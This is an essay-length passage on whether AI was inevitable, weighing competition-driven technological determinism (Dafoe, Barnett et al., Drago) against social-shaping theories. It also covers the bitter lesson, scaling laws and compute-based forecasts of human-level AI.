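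The First World War gives some idea of what happens when researchers stop sharing knowledge. It delayed scientific journals sent between enemy countries by more than a year. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), which found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Judging by paper titles, the two sides' subjects also drifted further apart each year until the war ended. We would expect this if scientists had been making similar discoveries partly because they read the same journals, although their subjects may also have diverged because the two sides had different military needs.

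The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had defeated him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics as a whole. Perhaps each side had already found the most important ideas independently, or those ideas had already crossed the Iron Curtain.

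Even a truly independent multiple shows only that a discovery was likely once its prerequisites existed. Hall and Héroult both needed a strong supply of electricity, so their success in the same year is little evidence that the world was bound to have electric generators by 1886. Uncertainty adds up over a long chain of prerequisites, which weakens the case for inevitability even if generators, and the things they depended on, also had several inventors. Suppose an invention needs five earlier discoveries, and each had an 88% chance of being made within 20 years without its actual discoverer, as in Clancy's 10% case. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five would have been made in that time is 0.88^5, or about 53%.

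An invention is more likely to be made if inventors have more time or can replace a missing part with something else. A steam engine and an electric motor can both pull a train, for instance, so the railway didn't depend on either one. How inevitable AI was therefore depends partly on how many routes led to it, and on whether they all needed the same few things, such as fast and cheap computers.

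## Does competition force societies toward the same technologies?

The technologies a society ends up with depend on competition as well as on inventors, because rival firms, armies and states push it to adopt whatever works best. This pressure is the basis of the strongest case for *technological determinism*, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

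Karl Marx wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam mill a society with an industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner took up this remark in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), and Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits him with renewing the debate among historians of technology. *Water Above the Ocean*, a recent essay by a self-described technodeterminist, gives examples from farming of technology shaping society. Rice needs irrigation that many households must run together, while a single family can grow wheat. Where farmers use hoes instead of ploughs, physical strength matters less, women do more of the valuable work, and society tends to be less patriarchal.

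These examples are about how a technology affects a society that already has it. A determinist also has to explain why societies can't choose a different technology. For example, people who disliked industrial capitalists could presumably have kept grinding their flour by hand.

### Selection by rivals

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how competition can push societies toward the same technologies, a process he calls military-economic adaptationism. Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must adopt it too or gradually lose trade, land and people to that group. Eventually most surviving societies use the technology, even if none of them wanted it. In a February 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to the old saying that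 technology only opens a door by saying that competition "forces us through".

How quickly a refusal becomes costly depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and the one that adopts a technology then grows faster by *g* a year. It will be *k* times as rich as the other after

t = ln(k) / g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the advantage is one percentage point a year, the adopter needs about 160 years to become five times as rich. If it is 20 points, the adopter needs about eight.

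Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the country limited its contact with the outside world. Dafoe says it even gave up guns, because the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make any. Historians disagree about how completely guns disappeared, but Japan certainly fell far behind Western armies and navies. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years a revolution had restored the emperor, and Japan began sending people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry.

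Dafoe searched for a case like this and admits that few are so clean, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. Japan also held out for more than two centuries, but it had the protection of the sea, which a country on the open steppe would have lacked.

Governments usually adopt a weapon before an enemy uses it against them, because they can imagine what would happen otherwise. Engineers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aeroplane after another. This foresight makes the theory harder to test. If a government builds a weapon out of fear, a determinist can attribute the decision to competition, and a critic to the leaders' ideology. Dafoe acknowledges this difficulty.

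### Close up and from far away

The most important condition on Dafoe's theory is the scale of study. Researchers who study the meetings and arguments behind a single machine usually conclude that people's interests and ideas decided how it turned out, a family of views called social shaping, while those who study whole centuries usually find patterns that nobody chose. Dafoe compares them to scientists studying water. Some show that wind makes waves and others that thrown rocks do, but both groups would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, even if she can't yet explain why.

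The effects of competition are hard to see over short periods because wars are rare. An engineer may work for 40 years without one, but over several centuries most societies fight. The theory is therefore little help in predicting which design a firm will choose this year, and more help in predicting what kinds of machine people will be using in a hundred years. It also predicts less where competition is weak. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although the fear of losing ground to a rival still influences governments.

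People who take a long view can also miss single events with lasting effects. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. He was right, and a different officer might have helped start a nuclear war. Societies recover from many shocks. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their pre-war economic growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. But competition can only bring societies back to a path if enough of them survive to compete.

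Dafoe thinks individuals can still make a difference. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and he told 80,000 Hours that he went there partly because, at pivotal moments, a lot depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. But he also thinks the wider system can cancel out what individuals do. For example, safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped make AI assistants useful. Dafoe suggested that without those researchers, the market might have produced the same method about two years later.

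### The case that AI's future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this kind of determinism to AI. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the bottom. Their argument has four premises:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, so societies develop them in roughly the same order.
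2. Societies with no contact still arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. Nobody can refuse for long a technology that gives a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute.
4. Full automation, meaning AI that replaces human workers instead of assisting them, gives such an advantage.

They conclude that full automation is coming, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

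The three authors have an interest in this conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, works towards automating the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Luke Drago, who wrote the most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, has an opposing interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to help people stay in work. He thinks the recruiting undermines Mechanize's case for inevitability, since nobody has to work for something that is bound to happen. But someone can consistently believe that automation is inevitable and still want it sooner.

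### How fixed is the order?

Some inventions depend on earlier ones, as a telescope needs ground lenses and an electric light needs a supply of electricity. Barnett and colleagues also point to their estimate that GPT-4 came only two years after there was enough compute to train it, and to simultaneous inventions. Simultaneous inventions are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody records the inventions that everyone missed.

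Prerequisites fix the order of inventions only within a single line, where each invention needs the one before it. If ten inventions are split into two independent lines of five, they can appear in 252 different orders, compared with only one if all ten are in the same line. Drago similarly argues that nobody needs bigger arrows to build a bigger shield, and that nothing about computers requires tools for attacking them to come before tools for defending them.

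Demand narrows the possibilities further. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, but hardly anyone would have had a use for it. Dafoe, who gives this example, thinks deliberately changing the order in which technologies are invented is worthwhile but hard. Someone has to find two feasible next steps, when knowing even one would be enough to start a good business, and then foresee where each would lead.

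Societies have sometimes developed technologies much earlier than competition would have led them to. Drago's best example is the Apollo programme, in which the US government put people on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. He also mentions an astronomical calculating machine built by the Greeks in the second century BC. Nobody made anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD, so a technology can arrive about 1,500 years early and then disappear. Some inventions must come before others, as lenses must come before telescopes, but a society can still take very different routes through the inventions open to it.

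### What the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list many similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. The table shows some of these similarities alongside differences they leave out.

| | Spain | Aztec Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Irrigation and terraces | Irrigation and terraces |
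| Cities | Street grids around plazas | Street grids around plazas |
| Government | Monarch, nobles, tax officials | Monarch, nobles, tax officials |
| Zero | Learned from India through the Arab world | Developed in Mesoamerica |
| Wheels | Carts, wagons, potter's wheels | Toys |
| Blades | Steel | Mostly obsidian, a volcanic glass |
| Ships | Crossed oceans | Canoes |

Some of the similarities are striking. Writing, for example, also arose in Mesoamerica with no help from the Old World. But a long list of similarities is weaker evidence than it looks, because Old World societies did not develop separately. Europe, Asia and North Africa had been exchanging crops, tools and ideas for thousands of years, and the Spanish did not invent zero themselves. For many technologies there are only two independent histories to compare, one on each side of the Atlantic, fewer than the twelve flasks in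 Lenski's experiment.

The wheel is the clearest case of societies failing to converge on a technology. One common explanation for why Mesoamerica didn't use carts is that it had no animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas of South America had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The llamas are weak evidence, because many Inca roads had steps, which are difficult for carts. His point about handcarts is stronger, because the Maya built straight, paved causeways, one of them over 60 miles long, and still carried everything instead of using carts.

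So people who understood the wheel went without carts for centuries. A determinist can answer that they needed more time. Drago objects that no evidence could refute this answer, but evidence could refute it if the determinist set a deadline. For example, it is false that every society that knows of the wheel has carts within a few centuries. The claim that every society gets carts eventually is much harder to test and much less useful for predicting AI.

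The Spanish brought carts to Mexico. The Aztec capital fell within about two years of Cortés's arrival. Steel and horses helped him win, but so did smallpox and many thousands of local allies. Spanish technology then spread with Spanish rule. Competition between societies in contact thus gave Mexico technologies that 10,000 years of separate development had not. This is better evidence for Dafoe's theory than for the idea that isolated societies converge. So is another of Drago's examples. States never arose in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, which he attributes to the lack of the competition that produced states elsewhere.

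Barnett and colleagues also point to evolution as an analogy. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes the octopus, separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that there are many ways to survive, since spiders have eight eyes and birds can fly. Both are right, because animals can converge when they face the same problem but not when they live differently. The analogy doesn't show whether firms and countries using AI will all face the same problem.

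### Advantages that nobody can refuse

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take many decades to bring benefits. They say governments failed to control technologies that had no substitute. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but couldn't hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years.

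In all of these cases, the technology already existed and a government failed to stop others from using or copying it. The cases are evidence about how technologies spread, and only indirectly about whether anyone can decide not to build one. Technologies can also spread slowly even when the incentive to copy them is large. China kept silk-making secret from the West for several centuries after the Silk Road opened, despite the enormous rewards for stealing it. Keeping such a secret would be harder today.

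Drago's main objection is that the premise may be true by definition. If every adopted technology counts as decisive and every refused one counts as unimportant, no case could contradict the premise. Nobody in this dispute has run a fair test, which would first estimate the advantage a technology gives, for example in economic growth or military strength, and then count how many societies refused the technology.

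He also points out that a technology that is irreplaceable today may become replaceable if someone pays to develop a substitute. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and they now compete on cost. Dafoe is more doubtful that this changes much. He suspects that even with a large early investment, a different technology often wouldn't have beaten the one that won, because costs and benefits matter more than early choices.

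Competition itself can also change. If rival countries could make an agreement and check that everyone kept it, none of them would have to adopt a technology just to keep up. Humanity may be getting better at coordinating, and a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its technologies deliberately. But even if the trend is real, it could take a century or more to produce such a civilisation, while competition may push societies to automate within a few decades. The possibility of coordination weakens the claim that nobody could ever refuse a decisive advantage, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to refuse one soon.

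### A tool or a replacement

Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to show why full automation would win. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be there, so the number of people limits how many rooms get cleaned, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no people at all. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to hold for virtually every job, and they expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind quickly.

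Full automation may have less of an advantage over a good AI assistant than this suggests. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a job in almost no time and a person does the rest. The person can then produce 1 / (1 − s) times as much as before, which is 10 times if *s* is 90% and 100 times if it is 99%. Removing the person saves little money if her wages are now a small part of the cost, but it saves a lot of time if everything else has to wait for her. In a battle or a cyberattack, for example, the side that stops to ask a human may lose.

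The same formula is a reason for people who want AI to protect jobs to worry. When 99% of the work is automated, a firm needs one worker to produce what used to take a hundred, so it would need all hundred only if its customers bought a hundred times as much.

Drago thinks AI that assists people could compete for a long time. More individuals buy it than companies buy automation, so its makers can learn faster, much as solar manufacturers did. He wants developers to give people AI systems that work only for them, and to build powerful systems for narrow tasks, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also worries that the chance could pass, since people who have lost their wages can't buy tools. In that respect the market resembles Arthur's model of lock-in. But if replacing workers turns out to be far cheaper than assisting them, no realistic early lead would lock in the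 assistants. Drago's case also relied partly on how poor AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved a lot since.

The outcome therefore depends on how much the last human part of a job costs and how much it slows the work down, which will differ between, say, accountancy and childcare. Barnett and colleagues make a good case that some firms will automate some jobs completely, but one example about cleaning rooms is weak evidence that virtually all jobs will be automated this way.

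### Whether, when and in what form

The competitive argument is strongest on whether a technology appears at all, because one willing builder is enough. *Water Above the Ocean* replies to the image of the stream by noting that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king, and insulting him is a crime. But the Amish live inside a country whose army and economy use the machines they refuse, and their refusal stopped nobody else from building them. For AI to stay unbuilt, every group able to build it would have to keep refusing, which is unlikely if the advantage is large and there are several such groups. If only one group could build it, that group would face much less competitive pressure.

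The argument is much weaker on timing. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can cause delay, and in Japan the delay lasted more than two centuries. If AI added 20 percentage points to annual growth, a country that refused it would fall far behind within a few years. If it added one point, falling that far behind might take several generations. Nobody has yet measured which figure is closer to the truth.

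As for the form a technology takes, competition rewards whatever makes its users richer or stronger, and it doesn't favor one design over another that does this equally well. The same invention can also have quite different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of characters, so movable type changed China much less than it changed Europe. *Water Above the Ocean* makes a similar point about the British Empire, whose breakup it presents as inevitable. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Similarly, two kinds of AI could be equally profitable but differ greatly in how well people can control them, and competition alone would give no reason to expect the safer one.

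## How far do societies choose the form that a technology takes?

When several designs would make their users equally rich or strong, competition can't explain why one won. Sociologists and historians of social shaping look instead at who wanted a technology, what they wanted it for, and who had the power to get it. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected much of this work in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). They thought people too often asked only what technology does to society, and not what had shaped the technology.

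A chapter by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains why refrigerators hum. The noise comes from an electric motor, and American households could once buy a nearly silent gas refrigerator that had no motor. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attributes the electric motor's success to the power industry's influence over what people bought. Electricity companies had a lot to gain from a machine that runs day and night. Households would probably have bought some kind of refrigerator anyway, so the industry's influence better explains which kind they bought than why they bought one.

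### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known method in this tradition is the *social construction of technology*, which Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, illustrated with the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had its pedals on a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once and carried the rider forward by

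distance = π × diameter

or about 4.7 metres for a wheel 1.5 metres across. A bigger wheel was therefore faster, but it also meant a longer fall.

The method starts by identifying the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who see the machine in the same way. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, young athletic men saw the Ordinary bicycle as a machine for impressing women, while women saw it as a machine that caught their skirts and threw them off. These groups disagreed about whether the bicycle already worked. The young men rode mainly for sport and had little reason to want a safer machine.

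The researcher then lists each group's problems and the possible solutions, which need not be technical. A woman who couldn't ride in a skirt could use a tricycle, wait for a lower bicycle, or wear trousers if other people stopped objecting. In the 1880s makers offered many designs, including a low "safety" bicycle with a chain to the back wheel. *The Mechanical Horse* (Guroff, 2016) quotes an American observer who predicted in late 1887 that the safety wouldn't hurt sales of the Ordinary. He expected it to attract doctors and other professional men who were afraid of the high machine, but the two designs coexisted only for a short time.

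*Closure* is the point at which the groups stop arguing and one design becomes standard. Sometimes a maker announces that the problem is solved, for example by advertising a bicycle as safe. In other cases people adopt a design because it solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. John Dunlop wanted his air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes, explains that few people liked the tyre at first, and sporting cyclists didn't care about vibration. They took to it when it turned out to be faster. A 1901 writer in IceniCAM's *Cycling Corner* called the extra speed an accident, and pointed out that a very similar tyre, patented in 1845, had been no use to anyone.

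Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a process lasting from 1879 to 1898, not as a single event in 1884. By 1898, people took its low wheels, diamond-shaped frame, rear chain and air tyres for granted.

But the method leaves out the part that engineering played in the bicycle's form. With a chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel only 0.75 metres across covers the same 4.7 metres. The chain let a bicycle be both low and fast, and without it the wishes of women and doctors would not have produced a bicycle that racers also wanted. Van de Poel (2020), in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, objects that the theory gives no independent place to technical feasibility.

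Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object instead that Pinch and Bijker's original version does little to link closure to the wider society and its politics, which is the method's final step. That version treats the groups as if they were equally powerful and all present, and it doesn't explain why one group's view wins. A researcher who finds groups by asking each one to name the others can easily miss people whom everyone ignored. Bijker's later history of the bicycle gives manufacturers, Parliament and advertising a bigger part than the one he wrote with Pinch.

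A design can also start changing again after closure. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen 1993), as Klein and Kleinman describe it, linked the constant redesign of mountain bikes to flexible production methods that emerged in the mid-1970s. Manufacturers have less reason to settle on one design when changing it costs less.

### Three choices about AI

Chat assistants are a good case for Pinch and Bijker's method, because the same language model can become many different products. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 mainly to programmers, who built their own tools on it. Companies could have continued to sell separate products for translators, lawyers and advertisers. A student may see a chatbot as a tutor while her teacher sees it as a way to cheat. The school could ask for a version that gives hints instead of answers, ban the chatbot, or change what it counts as cheating.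 But the teacher may not be a customer, so the company has less reason to listen to her, an imbalance that worries Klein and Kleinman.

General assistants might have won anyway for technical reasons too, because one model can serve all these groups, while a separate model for each would need its own data and training. It is easier to imagine a world with more specialised products built on general models than one in which nobody sold a general assistant.

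Companies also choose between automating jobs and assisting the people who do them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that this choice depends on who has power over the direction of technology, and that societies can change it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to choose machines that imitate workers over machines that extend what workers can do. Workers who lose their jobs to machines also lose bargaining power, and with it their influence over later choices about technology.

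Governments can use taxes to influence whether firms automate. Suppose an employee costs a firm 100 before tax and software that does the same work costs 110. If tax adds 25% to wages but only 5% to software, the employee costs 125 and the software 115.5, so the firm automates. If the tax rate were the same on both, it would keep the employee. But if the software costs 20, no likely change in the tax rates would save the job. Governments therefore have most influence while people and machines cost about the same.

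Developers also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. In 2023 Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, while OpenAI kept those of GPT-4 to itself. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves, and the developer can't take the weights back. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off, but everyone else depends on its decisions.

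In a 1980 essay that van de Poel summarises, the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished between technologies that are political because of how someone designed them and technologies that by their nature need a particular kind of power. As an example of the first kind, he thought American universities had built huge plazas to defuse student protests, when they could have built something else. The atomic bomb seemed to him to be the second kind, because it needed authoritarian control whatever its design. Open weights look like the first kind, a free choice, as long as the models are fairly harmless. If a model could help almost anyone cause a disaster, governments might insist on secrecy, which would move AI closer to the second kind.

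### Easy to steer when young

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that society shapes a technological system most when the system is young, and that the system shapes society more once it is large and old. He called this *technological momentum*. One of his examples was the German chemical firm BASF, which built large plants to make ammonia at high pressure before and during the First World War. After the war it needed a new use for its engineers and equipment, so it began making methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without help, and in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had become part of, found a buyer in the new Nazi government.

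Momentum is broader than the lock-in of Arthur's model, because it also includes people's careers, training and political connections. An AI company with expensive data centres and thousands of language-model specialists has a similar reason to look for more uses for them, even where another kind of system might do better.

This creates a problem that the writer David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects, and by the time they do, it's hard to change. One response is to try to predict the effects early, but van de Poel prefers to delay lock-in and experiment on a small scale, as doctors do before they prescribe a new drug widely. Small trials would reveal a lot about an AI tutor, but less about effects that appear only when most people use a system, such as a fall in wages across a profession.

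How much time societies have to choose the form AI takes depends on how fast it spreads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had reorganised their factories around electricity.

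They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much those people use it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A survey that counts every firm with at least one AI user is therefore a poor test of their argument, whichever year it comes from. The share of working hours in which people use AI would be a better test, as would evidence that firms had reorganised around it.

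The figures for 2024 also predate most of the agents now on sale. An agent that can do a whole task may need much less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of it. Adoption is most likely to be fast in software, where programmers can often test the results easily and a mistake rarely injures anyone, while hospitals have better reasons to wait.

### Arguments about the future and arguments about history

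Van de Poel sorts views about technology into three groups. Some people are technological determinists, including many of AI's greatest enthusiasts and many of those who most fear it. Others see technology as a human product that designers can shape to fit human values. Van de Poel prefers a third view, that technology and society change each other, some developments are very hard to redirect, and even good planning leaves surprises. He admits it is hard to show that this view describes the world better than the others. It does fit the history of the bicycle, in which riders' wishes and the chain both mattered and the air tyre surprised everyone.

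Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that people who expect AI to transform society disagree with sceptics more about how history works than about the technology. They identify three underlying questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will keep speeding up. They think science can't prove an answer to any of them.

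The dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is a good example. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. Early data can't easily settle this. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double each year, but only one has a ceiling, at 1,000:

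| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, accelerating growth and an S-curve look almost the same, although they lead to completely different futures. Both kinds of forecast have failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it reached about 92%.

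Fisher and Severini probably underestimate what evidence can do. A machine that does most people's work would transform the economy whether or not philosophers agreed to call it intelligent, so the first question matters less than they suggest. Evidence can also help answer the third question. They cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep up the same pace. People can test whether AI systems can supply that effort.

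*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2024. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces years of competing research and investment to "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this makes the decisions of particular firms and investors look like the next step in a process that nobody chose.

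The evidence is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. The passage by Amodei that Barkett relies on most is about humanity moving towards democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei says this is perhaps only a statistical tendency. Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett doesn't study how readers reacted. The language also doesn't show whether the claim is true, since a company may have an interest in calling something inevitable even when it really is inevitable.

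### Form and capability

Winner accepted that his fellow scholars' ideas, such as competing meanings, were useful for reconstructing past choices, but he called them "distinctly impotent" for decisions that are still open. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes him in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Zachary thinks little has changed in 25 years, and that politicians and engineers still talk about AI as something that happens to society from outside.

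Part of the reason may be that these theories explain the form of a technology much better than they explain whether a powerful capability appears at all. Sporting cyclists helped decide which tyre became standard. But even without them, somebody would probably have built a low bicycle with a chain, because so many other people had a use for one.

Constructivists can answer that capabilities also depend on who wants them. In his history of nuclear missile guidance, which Klein and Kleinman mention, MacKenzie argued that missiles became so accurate because particular military organisations wanted accuracy and paid for it, not because guidance naturally gets better. Similarly, AI researchers measure progress with tests that somebody chose. If hospitals had paid for most of the research, systems might now be better at diagnosis and worse at programming.

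This answer is convincing for capabilities that only a few organisations want or can afford. It is weaker for a capability like writing software, which almost every industry would pay for, because removing any one customer would leave plenty of others.

People can still decide what to do with a capability that exists. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes up the historian Alex Roland's version of the saying that technology opens a door. People act when they invent something and again when they use it. Dafoe replies that competition pushes them to use it. Jedlička agrees with determinists about some hard limits, such as the energy that machines need, but thinks they underestimate how often people organise to resist or redirect a technology.

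As Dafoe suggests, both sides can be right at different scales, but the shorter scale still matters to the people living through it. If a design becomes standard in five years and competition takes fifty to replace it, people will live for decades with a choice that looks trivial in the long run.

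## Did cheaper computing make modern AI inevitable?

Modern AI needs an enormous amount of computation, which got steadily cheaper for decades. Many people conclude that AI arrived about when it was due. They argue that methods using a lot of compute keep beating methods built on human expertise, so somebody was going to build powerful AI soon after the compute became affordable, whatever researchers preferred in the meantime.

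### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He thinks researchers keep missing the lesson because their projects are short. Within one project the available compute hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. Over a longer period much more compute becomes available, but programs built around expert knowledge are often badly suited to using it.

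He gives four cases. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

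Sutton picked these cases after the results were known, and nobody has counted the compute-hungry methods that failed. The winning methods also used some human knowledge. Grandmasters helped prepare the chess computer, and Sutton himself notes that vision networks still use convolution, the human idea of looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image. His cases are good evidence about which broad family of methods tends to win, but little evidence about which method within it wins, or when.

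### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a formula for how much a model improves as it gets more compute. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers measure how badly they do it with a number called the loss. In its simplest form, the law is

loss = E + k / C^a

where C is the compute used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers find by experiment. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a at 0.093 for small transformers. Ten times as much compute then cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

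Although these returns are poor, their regularity made large investments easier to justify. A company could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a giant model before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Investors couldn't use the formula to predict what a model would be able to do at a given loss, or whether anyone would pay for it.

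Researchers got the scaling law wrong at first. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for bigger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model's size and its training data should grow at the same rate. A scaling law also describes only one way of building a model, and other designs can have different curves.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

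Sutton isn't sure that language models are a success for the bitter lesson, though many people treat them as its greatest one. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to run out of text, and he expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to outperform them. Language models would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

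Patel objected that a model trained on text can later learn by trial and error, as models already do with mathematics problems. Sutton replied that researchers could have started from human knowledge in all the earlier cases too, but in practice they always got stuck on that approach. So far the evidence favours Patel, since much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning applied to language models, but it doesn't settle what will work best in ten years.

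Sutton has since acted on his view. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

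If he is right, cheap compute made it likely that some compute-intensive learning method would outperform the others, but not that this method would be the language model. Language models also needed trillions of words of text, which people had put online for other reasons. Without the web, researchers with the same chips might have concentrated on robots or games.

### Forecasts from computing power

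If compute sets the date of AI, people who extrapolated the growth of compute should have been able to predict that date. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several times. He started from the retina, as he explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one, which makes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take

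100,000 × 1 billion = 100 trillion instructions per second.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI by 2010 | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines match the brain's computing power in the 2020s | About right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power by about 2019 | Too early, on his own estimate of the brain |
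| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI around 2025–28, with a 90% chance of 2018–36 | Open |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Human-level AI around the 2050s | Open, but probably too late |

Moravec's 1988 forecast failed even though, according to the wiki entry *Hans Moravec*, he got the growth of processing power almost exactly right. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) was also right about hardware. A top gaming graphics card now does around 100 trillion simple calculations a second. But training GPT-3 took about 10^23 calculations, which would keep one such card busy for more than 30 years. Matching the brain's speed costs much less than training a large model. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gave 2050 as the date when machines with this much power would start to rival human intelligence.

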